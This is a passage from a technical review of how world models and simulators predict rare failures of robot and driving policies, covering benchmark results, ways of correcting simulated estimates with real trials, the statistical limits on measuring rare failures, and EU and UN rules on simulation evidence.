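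Training on targeted data can correct a model's predictions of what happens in a crash while distorting its estimate of how often crashes happen. Suppose 10 of 1,000 close encounters end in a crash, and people upload all 10 crashes but only 90 of the safe outcomes. A model trained on the uploads learns a crash probability of 10% instead of 1%. Developers have to correct for this selection, which requires an estimate of the true crash rate from a source other than the uploads.

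Extreme-value methods instead extrapolate from moderately rare events to rarer ones. For many distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/s), a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit.

Suppose X is how hard a car must brake to avoid a collision, and the car crashes if X exceeds 8 m/s². One encounter in 1,000 requires more than 4 m/s², and s is 0.5 m/s².

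| Shape ξ | Estimated crashes per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.0 × 10^-10 |
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-7 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 × 10^-6 |

With 100 recorded encounters above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can't reliably distinguish these three shapes, even though the highest crash rate they imply is about 27,000 times the lowest. This illustrates Li and colleagues' objection that extreme-value methods rest on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail.

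Researchers have applied the same ideas to generative models. *Radial Tail Repair* (2026) corrects the frequency and size of a trained model's extreme samples but keeps the relationships the model has learned between variables, so it would not correct a model that wrongly treats slippery roads and poor visibility as independent. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* replaces bell-curve noise with heavier-tailed noise, uses one setting to control how heavy the tail is, and reports better estimates of extremes in weather data. But *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) finds that errors from training can accumulate during sampling and outweigh the benefit when data are limited.

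Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Diffusions*, adapt a diffusion model to predict outcomes under extreme conditions. The adapted model clearly outperformed standard diffusion on two synthetic datasets and one financial one. A driving equivalent might be predicting how other drivers behave in exceptionally heavy rain. All of these methods need a quantity that becomes more extreme as failure approaches, such as braking or rainfall. They help little when a car crashes because its software misclassifies a motorcycle as a shadow, since every measured speed and distance may be ordinary until it is too late to brake.

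## What has been measured about world models' errors on failures

Real one-in-a-million failures are too rare to check a world model against, so the direct measurements come from robot policies that fail in a large share of their attempts.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and three reference environments. The reference environments were two conventional simulators, LIBERO with one robot arm and RoboTwin with two, and a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They did 1,500 reference runs in LIBERO, 5,000 in RoboTwin and 400 on the humanoid, with 50 for each combination of task and policy. Each world-model run started from the same image, robot state and instruction as one of the reference runs, and the policy then acted on generated images. The researchers also ran the policies a second time in both simulators from the same starting scenes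 to measure how much results differ by chance.

### Why and where policies fail

Two experts decided whether each failed run was a planning failure, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. A third settled disagreements. Let f_plan and f_exec be the shares of all reference runs that end in each type of failure, and g_plan and g_exec the same shares in the world model. The error for one policy on one task is

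½ × (|f_plan − g_plan| + |f_exec − g_exec|)

The world models' error, averaged over the RoboTwin tasks and policies, ranged from 15.9 percentage points for the best model to 33.5 for the worst, compared with 6.1 for repeated simulator runs.

This measure mixes mistakes about why a policy fails with mistakes about how often it fails. If a policy drops the object in 20% of reference runs and 60% of simulated ones, and never plans badly in either, every simulated failure is of the right type but the error is still 20 points.

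The experts also marked the stage at which each run went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. The stage error adds up the differences in frequency over all stages, so it can range from 0 to 2. For each task, the researchers then calculated how well the model reproduced the differences among five policies, both in overall success and in how often they failed at each stage. These are the RoboTwin results:

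| World model | Type error (points) | Stage error | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of stage frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 15.9 | 0.655 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 | 0.721 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 0.633 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 21.1 | 0.783 | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 23.6 | 0.751 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 33.5 | 0.817 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
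| DreamDojo | 22.4 | 0.667 | −0.307 | −0.123 |
| Repeated simulator runs | 6.1 | 0.094 | 0.942 | 0.903 |

Correlations between unrelated numbers across five policies have a standard deviation of 0.5, which falls to about 0.11 when averaged over 20 tasks. DW05's success correlation of 0.597 is therefore well above chance, so its results give some indication of which policies succeed more often. They give almost no indication of where each policy tends to fail, because the stage correlation of 0.052 is indistinguishable from zero.

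One task was to sort three blocks by size. With a policy called FastWAM, 66% of the RoboTwin runs failed while the robot was grasping the smallest block and 16% while it was placing a block. In DW05, the figures were 20% and 24%. The total failure rate across all stages was almost the same, 88% in RoboTwin and 86% in DW05, so DW05 would have seemed very accurate if judged by success rate alone. An engineer who relied on it might have worked on placing blocks, when the policy's main weakness was picking up small ones.

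The success correlations in the table are far below the 0.95 or more that some developers report for their own models. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, so distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones did not improve a model's score. Three of the five policies were versions of the same policy, π0.5, trained on different amounts of data. The models may also have performed worse because the researchers adapted them using expert data, which probably contain few failures, and used only one camera view.

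Some models did better on the real humanoid, which swept up trash and put clothes in a basket. The average type error ranged from 9.2 points for GE-Sim 2.0 to 23.6 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. The average stage error ranged from 0.337 for A2World to 0.834 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. The researchers didn't repeat the real trials to measure chance variation. Two independent samples of 50 runs with the same true failure frequency of 30% differ by about 7 points on average, so much of GE-Sim 2.0's type error could be noise. Results also varied between the two tasks. A2World's stage correlation was 0.47 for sweeping and 0.05 for collecting clothes, although four policies per task are too few for a reliable figure.

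### Scene changes that turn success into failure

Zhang and colleagues also searched each simulator for pairs of scenes that differed only in the position, orientation or size of one object, but in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points. After selecting 60 pairs per simulator, they measured the success rates again with new runs, so that a lucky first measurement wouldn't exaggerate the difference. They then ran the policy ten times in each scene in each world model.

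In RoboTwin, the best world model for each kind of change identified which of two scenes had the lower success rate 68.5% of the time for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Using repeated simulator runs instead gave the correct answer 95% to 100% of the time. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in success rate. In one task, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of 20 points.

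The 95.2% partly reflects the choice of pairs. No model can overstate a change of 100 points, and when the true change is large, even random errors usually make the predicted change smaller. The 420 comparisons also reuse the same 60 pairs for all seven models. The average error in the predicted change is stronger evidence: it was between 46 and 72 points, depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for repeated simulator runs.

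A model that understates a change can hide a danger by predicting success in both the original and changed scenes, or exaggerate it by predicting failure in both. Models exaggerated the danger in two LIBERO tasks. When the researchers turned a book from 40° to 50°, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three of the six models tested on that task predicted 0% success at both angles. In the other task, policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of reference runs, but in 98% to 100% of runs in DreamDojo.

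### Actions that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested whether a world model shows a failure when the robot's actions ought to cause one. They took the recorded commands from a successful run, kept the starting image, and changed the commands in one of six ways:

- halving the commands to the left hand's joints from 40% of the way through, so that the grip is too weak
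- cutting those commands to 2% while the robot carries the object, so that the object falls
- running the hand's movements ahead of the arm's, so that the hand opens too early
- making both arms shake during contact
- tilting both wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46°
- enlarging the left arm's approach by 30%, so that it overshoots the object.

For models that take text instead of motor commands, the researchers described the same faults in words, such as a grip force of only 0.1 newtons. They defined a model's *optimism bias* as the probability that its video shows success when the real actions would fail.

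The tests covered 12 versions of world models, half of which take motor commands. In those six, the altered actions led to the same outcome as the original ones in 51% to 87% of tests. In the six that take text, the range was 13% to 69%. Using a larger model did not reliably lower the rate, which was 51% for DreamDojo with 2 billion parameters and 87% with 14 billion. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, so each model was probably tested about 39 times, which would give a rate near 50% a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

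Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data that consist mostly of successes. A model can predict such recordings well by learning what usually follows from the starting image, with only a small adjustment for the actions:

p(video | image, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | image) × p_residual(video | image, actions)

Suppose the prior makes success 99 times as likely as failure, and the evidence from the altered actions favors failure by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 99 to 20 in favor of success, so the model still shows success 83% of the time.

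The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Further training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid raised the smaller DreamDojo's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, and its optimism bias from 51% to 77%. The larger version improved almost as much on ordinary tasks, but its bias stayed at 87%. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows realistic failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target, from a world model fine-tuned only on successes. These are selected examples, so they show that the model can generate failures but not that it does so at the right times.

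MiraBench's measurements also have weaknesses. A vision-language model compares late frames from the original and altered runs and judges whether the object is in the same general place or state. A test therefore counts as optimism even if the robot misses the object in both videos. A pilot study with human annotators doesn't resolve this problem because the paper reports the results inconsistently. For the text-based model Wan2.1, one table gives an optimism bias of 50.0% and an appendix gives 3.4%.

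Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered commands would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran commands altered in the same ways, at several strengths, in LIBERO. In one group of tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. An accurate model should predict success in such cases, so some of the optimistic predictions in MiraBench may be correct.

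However, Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in the 484 runs that did fail. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value for how well the task will turn out. It gave 79% of the failing action sequences a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failing actions and 0.603 for the successful ones they were derived from, so the model hardly distinguished them.

In one MiraBench example, the model Wan2.2 was instructed to generate a video of a robot that grasps a milk carton on a plate and tries to lift it but fails. The video shows a clean lift. The carton looks right in all 16 frames that the software checked, so a test of visual quality alone would miss the error. Because the instruction stated the outcome, the model contradicted its prompt rather than misjudging the effect of motor commands. In a test of a robot policy, the input doesn't state that the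 lift will fail, so the model has to predict the failure from the commands.

### Errors that make a policy look safer or worse

If a world model shows an object rising with a gripper that missed it, a failure becomes a success and the policy looks safer. *RoboProbe* (2026) checks for such errors by tracking the object and the gripper and flagging objects that start to move without plausible contact. *WorldPhy* (2026) also covers objects that keep following the gripper after it lets go. Other errors make the policy look worse by turning a success into a failure, such as when an object vanishes or slips out of a firm grip. Guo and colleagues observed another error with this effect in Ctrl-World, where the simulated robot didn't recover from a failed grasp as a real one would.

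A single model can make both kinds of error. Suppose it turns 30% of real failures into successes and 10% of real successes into failures. If the real success rate is s, the simulated rate is

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)

The errors cancel out at s = 0.75. Policies worse than that look better than they are, and policies better than that look worse.

This could explain why world models underestimate success in some studies, such as the one using Veo, and overestimate it in others. ProWorld fits this pattern, since before its developers added failure data, its fitted line overstated success for policies with real success rates below about 77% and understated it above that. In *GroundedDream*, Ctrl-World and a world model without improved physics both overestimated success, especially for the weakest versions of a policy, which made the differences between versions look smaller. Guo and colleagues had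 found that Ctrl-World underestimated success, so the direction of the error can change with the policies, the tasks and how developers adapt the model.

For a very reliable policy, false failures would also far outnumber real ones. If a policy really fails in 10 of 10,000 runs, a model with the error rates above would show about 1,006 failures, and engineers would have to find the 7 real ones among 999 false ones.

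Mistakes in judging the videos add to the uncertainty. In WorldFailBench, two AI models judged success from video and agreed in 90.1% of cases, and an expert decided the rest. People checked a sample of the cases where the AI models agreed and confirmed 97% of them. Judging errors of a few points can't explain type errors of 16 to 34 points. To check that they hadn't stopped the simulations too early, the researchers extended 3,500 failed RoboTwin runs that had reached the time limit, and only 17 then succeeded.

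Most of these comparisons use a conventional simulator as the reference, which has its own errors in friction and contact. Because the researchers adapted the world models to each simulator, these comparisons are a fair test of whether a model can learn how policies fail in a given environment. They don't show how large the errors would be for a real robot, and WorldFailBench has only two real-robot tasks.

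### Training on failures

If a lack of failures in the training data causes optimism, adding some should reduce it. ProWorld became less optimistic about weak policies when its training data included failures. *Physical Canvas* (2026) uses recordings of imperfect policies, including missed grasps and early releases, along with readings from touch sensors. *PlayWorld* learns from a robot's autonomous play. The mix of failure types it predicted broadly matched the real mix for several policies, and its predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.88. Each real rate came from only 20 trials, so its standard error could be up to 11 percentage points.

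*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced errors at contact without collecting new failures. The researchers changed where recorded arm movements ended and had the world model generate the results. A second model, trained on human annotations of videos from several world models, scored the generated videos for visible defects, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. The researchers then trained the world model to get better scores. In 160 tests with altered actions, the share of videos in which human annotators found faulty interactions fell from 48.12% to 6.25%.

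DreamTrue's estimates of success were also more accurate. For four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, its average error was 7.08 points, versus 12.92 for a baseline. The baseline overestimated weak policies the most. Its fitted line predicts 8.7% success for a policy that always fails, while DreamTrue's predicts about zero. The models received action sequences from the policies, so the test was not closed loop. The scoring model also can't detect every wrong outcome, because a video of the gripper narrowly missing an object may have no visible defect even when the real gripper would have caught it.

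Xu and colleagues executed altered runs and trained existing models on them, including the runs that still succeeded. In the LIBERO tasks that supplied these runs, the share of failing actions with a value above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four trained models. In the main model, the share of successful actions with a value of 0.5 or less rose from 31% to 38%, so some of the improvement came from lower values overall. But the model also became better at distinguishing successes from failures, as the probability that a random success received a higher value than a random failure rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.74.

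In another group of LIBERO tasks, only 2.5% of failing actions had a value above 0.5, but fewer than 1% of successful actions did, so looking only at optimism would have been misleading.

The source of the failures also affected the results. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations with training on 140 failures that a policy produced itself. The gap between the average values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations and only 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. An altered run begins exactly like the original, which may help the model learn what the changed actions caused. However, the test also used altered demonstrations, which favoured the model trained on them.

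One test used 30 action sequences that fail when a real robot arm uses them to move a cup. A version of Ctrl-World with extra training only on successful runs generated outcomes that looked successful for 27 of them. When 90 failed runs and 24 altered but successful ones were added to the training, the number fell to 10. Human raters, who checked half of the cases, saw success less often, in 8 of 15 cases before any extra training and in none of 15 after the training that included failures.

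Xu and colleagues could not establish that what the model learned from the cup carried over to picking up a cube. If such training has to be repeated for each kind of object, developers will have to execute new failures each time, in a simulator or on a robot. Failures with a cup are easy to stage, but nobody can safely stage a robot dropping a knife on someone's hand, so data on such failures would have to come from a simulator, a dummy or rare accidents.

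## Correcting simulated results with real trials

Suppose a robot arm tries to put a cup into a bowl in 100 real scenes and succeeds in 70. A tester runs the same 100 scenes in a simulator and gets 60 successes, so the simulator underestimates the success rate on these scenes by 10 percentage points. The tester then runs 10,000 more scenes only in the simulator, and 58% succeed. Adding the 10 points gives an estimated real success rate of 68%.

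The estimate is lower than the 70% seen in the real trials because the 100 scenes were slightly easier than average for the simulated robot, and so probably for the real one too. Let Y_i be 1 if real trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let f_i be the simulated result for the same scene. With n pairs and N further simulations, the estimate is

ŝ = (1/n) × [(Y_1 − f_1) + … + (Y_n − f_n)] + (1/N) × [f_{n+1} + … + f_{n+N}]

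The first term is called the rectifier. On average, it equals the real success rate minus the simulated one, and the second term equals the simulated rate. Adding them cancels the simulated rate, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. Statisticians call this technique prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and named their method SureSim.

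### When simulation adds information

A poor simulator doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the random error larger:

Var(ŝ) = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

Suppose simulation and reality agree in 80 of the 100 pairs. The real robot succeeded 10 more times than the simulated one, so the other 20 pairs must be 15 in which only the real robot succeeded and 5 in which only the simulated one did. The average squared difference is 0.20 and the square of the average difference is 0.01, so Var(Y − f) is 0.19 and the standard error is 0.044. The standard error from the 100 real trials alone is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046, so adding the 10,000 simulations barely reduces it.

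If 90 pairs agree, the standard error falls to 0.030, which would take about 230 real trials to match without the simulator. If only 70 agree, it rises to 0.054, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The simulator reduces the error only when more than about 78 pairs agree. That is a demanding standard, since two unrelated sets of results with these success rates would agree in 54 cases out of 100.

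### SureSim on a real robot arm

SureSim's confidence interval is valid if the scenes are independent draws from the distribution of interest, the tester randomly chooses which scenes to run in the real world, and every score lies between known limits. The tester also has to finish tuning the simulator before the paired trials, because tuning it on those trials would make its errors look smaller than they are.

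SureSim derives the interval from an imaginary betting game. For each possible success rate m, a gambler starts with one unit and bets on successive results that the true rate is not m. If the true rate is m, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units. SureSim therefore rules out, with 90% confidence, every m for which the gambler reaches ten units. This works for any number of trials, whereas the standard errors above rely on a bell-curve approximation. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends a related method so that testers can check the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough.

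Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each object for a physics simulator. They used 60 pairs at a time and gave partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an object without placing it.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
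|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the second experiment, running more than about 500 additional simulations did not improve the results, because by then the 60 measured differences were the main source of error.

The third experiment is the most relevant to safety. With the hardest starting position left out, π0 averaged 0.983 in real trials. Its real results had almost no variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulator's failures, which were unrelated to the real ones, only added noise. Developers of a very reliable robot should expect the same unless their simulator can predict individual failures.

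A tester who analyses the data both with and without the simulator can't just report the narrower interval, because choosing after seeing the results raises the chance of error. SureSim has a hedged version that splits the permitted chance of error between the two analyses in advance. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which uses a related estimator, also requires testers to fix the formula before they collect the data.

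The experiments met the first condition only approximately, because the further simulations used objects from a public collection rather than more of the same toys. In the second experiment, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. If the other objects were harder, they pulled the estimate down by nearly 5 points, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

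### Replacing the physics simulator with a world model

Badithela and colleagues left video world models to future work, but their proof also applies to these models because it allows the simulator to be any rule that turns a scene into a score. A world model could generate the videos and a vision-language model could score them. The scoring model's mistakes would cancel out on average, provided that people score the real trials correctly.

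A world model would also make it easier to pair each real trial with a simulation, because it can start from the trial's first camera image instead of a 3D model of every object. The additional simulations, those with no matching real trial, need starting images from the same distribution as the real trials. A tester could set out and photograph 1,000 scenes, then run the robot in 100 of them chosen at random. Generating the starting images would take less work, but any difference between generated and real scenes would bias the estimate, as SureSim's extra objects may have done.

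It is unclear how many real trials this correction would save, because most studies report how well a world model matches the success rates of whole policies. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists correlation and rank violation as the usual measures. In *Inertial Video World Models*, the success rates predicted by five world models differed from the real ones by 15.1 to 42.1 points on average. The rectifier would remove errors of that kind, but the number of trials saved depends on agreement in individual trials, which these averages don't show. The paired episodes that Ma and colleagues collected for WMBench are closer to the data needed. Using such pairs to choose between two world models would take several hundred of them, because that is how many are needed to tell two correlations apart, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

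World models also add their own randomness. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.7 in every scene, both in reality and in the model. With one rollout per scene, the variance of the difference between real and simulated results, Var(Y − f), is 0.42, twice the variance of the real results alone. Averaging many rollouts per scene nearly eliminates the model's contribution. SureSim similarly averaged simulated results over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one.

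Each new policy needs its own pairs of simulated and real trials, because a model's errors differ from one policy to another. In the DreamTrue tests by Li and colleagues, the errors over 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall bias of 0.42 points, but the typical error for a single combination was about 7 points.

### Control variates for driving logs

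The formula above subtracts the whole simulated result from the real one even when the simulator is a poor guide. The method of control variates scales the correction by a factor β:

ŝ_β = (average of Y) − β × (average of f over the pairs − average of f over the further simulations)

Setting β to 1 gives the earlier estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value of β and show that it gives a variance of

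(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the cup example, where real trials alone have a standard error of 0.046, the scaling makes this difference:

| Pairs that agree | Standard error with β = 1 | Standard error with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| 80 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 90 | 0.030 | 0.028 |

With 80 agreements the best β is about 0.54, and the estimate becomes 68.9%.

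With the best β, simulation can never make the estimate worse, but testers have to estimate both β and the variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues note that the resulting confidence interval has no guarantee for small samples. When they tested the interval using one simulator as a stand-in for reality, it could become less reliable as they added simulations.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to 138 recorded drives through intersections (n), a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 further simulations (N). Simulation cut the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 recordings for the same precision. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995. Even a perfect simulator could have cut the variance by only 85% with that many simulations, because the maximum reduction is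 N/(N + n), or 781/919.

Such a high correlation is less surprising given that the simulator rebuilt scenes the car had already driven, and the same driving policy controlled the car in the simulation and the real drives. Testing software that takes a different route through the intersection would depend more on parts of the scene that the simulator has to invent. The average closest distance is also much easier to estimate than a crash rate, because every drive provides a useful measurement. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers only averages and may miss safety-critical extremes.

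The correction hardly helped with a four-legged robot, where the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs of real and simulated trials to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and by their formula 145 pairs would be as informative as 200 real trials. Those 145 don't include the 50 used for training, so the full saving of 55 real trials would come only if the network could be reused or trained on other data.

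Control variates can also speed up tests run entirely in simulation. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used them to make Feng and colleagues' adversarial traffic tests about ten times faster. Because their method uses no real trials, it estimates the simulator's crash rate sooner but does not correct that rate to match the real one.

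### A hybrid protocol for manipulation

A laboratory that chooses its own paired trials could favour scenes in which its robot does well. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents this, as part of a test platform called MetaFine. The platform draws all the scenes in advance and randomly selects which ones the laboratory must run on a real robot. The laboratory scans its workspace with a phone to build a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction, simulates every scene and runs the selected ones on the robot. The platform then calculates and reports the corrected estimate.

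The researchers tried this with two policies that had to grasp a block shaped like a letter. For each policy they ran 1,000 simulations and three separate sets of 20 pairs, and compared the results with 300 other real trials.

| Policy | 300 real trials | 20 real trials alone | 20 pairs plus simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π0 | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

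The standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. This improvement is hard to explain because simulation and reality agreed in only 41 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 and 45 of 60 for π0. By the variance formula, the corrected estimates should have typical errors of about 12 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0, no smaller than those from 20 real trials alone. If the trials were independent, chance would produce spreads this small for both policies less than 1% of the time.

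70% and 66% are 4 points apart, but estimates from 20 pairs of yes-or-no results can differ only in steps of 5 points, so the researchers may have used a slightly different calculation. Averaged over the three sets, the corrected estimates were no closer to the 300-trial results than the uncorrected ones. The protocol is sound, but this test is weak evidence that it saves real trials.

### The limit for rare failures

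If a robot fails with probability μ, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − μ)^n, or about e^(−nμ). This falls to 5% when nμ is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

μ ≤ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 10^-4, the threshold He and colleagues cite for manipulation robots, takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 10^-6 takes 3 million. These figures use an approximation that is slightly off for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a stricter two-sided interval to calculate that 20 successes in 20 trials put the success rate above 83.2%, and warns that such bounds don't apply when conditions change.

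Simulation can't remove this limit by itself. The failure rate has two parts:

μ = P(real failure that the simulator predicts) + P(real failure that it does not)

More simulations can make the simulated failure rate more precise, but only real trials reveal how simulated results differ from real ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 1,000 real trials, the simulator predicts success in each of them, and 10 million further simulations contain no failure. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is then zero, and so is its calculated standard error, because no simulation failed and every real result matched its simulation. But one scene in 1,000 may contain a wet glass that the real robot always drops and the simulated one always holds. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 real trials included a wet glass, in which case the data would be the same as with a perfect simulator.

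Even when real failures do turn up, a simulator saves few trials unless it predicts them individually. If failures are rare both in reality and in simulation, ρ² is approximately

(share of real failures that the simulator predicts) × (share of predicted failures that are real)

If 90% of a simulator's failures were real and it reproduced 90% of real failures, it would cut the variance by 81%, so measuring a failure rate of 10^-6 to within 10% would take about 19 million real trials instead of 100 million. The world model in the earlier example would cut the variance by less than 0.5%, because only 7 of the 1,006 failures it showed in 10,000 runs were real, and it missed 3 real ones.

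Stronger conclusions require assumptions about which real failures the simulator can miss. Suppose it predicts failure in one scene in 1,000, and the robot really fails in 10% of those scenes. About 900 real trials on such scenes would measure the rate of correctly predicted failures, 10^-4 per scene, to within 10%. If the tester also assumes that the simulator predicts at least half of all real failures, the total failure rate is at most about 2 × 10^-4. But evidence for that assumption has to come from real failures found without the simulator, such as those in incident records.

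One can also assume that the simulator's error changes only gradually between similar situations. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses a limit on how fast the error changes to extend a guarantee from sampled states to all states, and the guarantee tightens as the samples become denser. The assumption is reasonable for a vehicle's speed, but less so for a grasp, where a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a glass slips.

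Testers can also choose more carefully which tests to run when they can run only a few. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, fit a fast approximate model to the results so far and use it to choose where to test next. They keep drawing some tests from the original distribution so that they eventually explore every region. Their tests are runs of a slow computer model, though, and testers of a real robot may run out of trials long before they find a rare failure this way.

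### Detecting when a world model is unreliable

Real trials are most useful where the world model is likely to be wrong, so developers want to identify those situations in advance. One approach is to train an ensemble of several models with different random starting values and compare their predictions. Disagreement suggests that the training data contain little information about the situation. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because models trained on the same recordings can share errors. Ensembles also require a lot of computation, and *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as generally impractical for video models with billions of parameters.

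Their alternative, C3, adds a small network to a single video model. For every small part of each compressed frame, this network estimates the probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold. During training, the software compares the generated video with the real one, sets y to 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if not, and applies the penalty (q − y)². If a part is accurate with probability p, the average penalty is

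p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. The network therefore does worse if its confidence is either too high or too low.

On recordings of a robot arm, confidence was well calibrated on average: parts with a confidence of 80% were accurate about 80% of the time. Confidence was less reliable for identifying the largest errors. The correlation between confidence and error, ideally −1, was −0.373 for a version with a fixed threshold and −0.172 for one with an adjustable threshold. For a third version, the correlation was positive until the researchers excluded the largest errors, which were rare in its training data.

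Good average calibration can also hide overconfidence where it matters. Suppose 99% of a frame is motionless background, where the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. In the other 1%, around the gripper, its predictions have 90% confidence but are right only half the time. The average calibration error is then 0.4 percentage points.

C3's colour-coded maps highlighted some serious errors, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper. Mei and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution detection, the ability to recognise inputs unlike the training data. They recorded 50 real runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper appearance, and the maps marked regions where the generated video went wrong. Calibration is guaranteed in theory only within the training distribution, so a tester would have to check it again for each new kind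 of scene.

*HaWMPO* trains a separate network to score eight frames at a time for hallucination, by generating video from recorded actions and comparing it with what the cameras filmed. It uses both successful and failed runs, because a generated video of a failure may be accurate.

Discarding the rollouts that such methods flag can make a robot look safer than it is, because unfamiliar scenes are often the dangerous ones. Suppose a detector flags 5% of scenes, and the real robot fails in 20% of those and 1% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.95%, but leaving out the flagged scenes would give 1%. It is better to run a larger share of the real trials on flagged scenes, then weight the failure rates of the two groups by how common each group is. Some real trials must still use unflagged scenes, since the detector can miss errors that the world model makes with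 high confidence.

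## When simulated results count as evidence of safety

Before a manufacturer can sell a fully driverless vehicle in the European Union, a government authority has to approve the vehicle's driving system. Simulated results can form part of the evidence if the simulator meets the conditions in Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. These conditions cover every kind of simulator, whether engineers wrote its equations by hand or trained it on recordings.

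### EU and UN rules

The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that sets out what the simulator is for, its assumptions and limitations, the data behind it, how it compares with physical tests and how uncertain its results are. The authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The review produces an "envelope", the range of uses in which simulated results can support approval.

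Simulation alone isn't enough for approval. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, including roundabouts if the vehicle will encounter them, with other cars and a motorcycle present. These tests can reveal a gross mismatch between the simulated vehicle and the real one, though there are too few of them to measure a failure rate of 10^-6.

These simulation requirements date from 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left them unchanged when it allowed vehicles with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

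The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of UN Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Manufacturers would have to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) already has similar provisions for driver-assistance systems.

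Countries outside that agreement, such as the United States, can use a parallel UN technical regulation. A June 2026 amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

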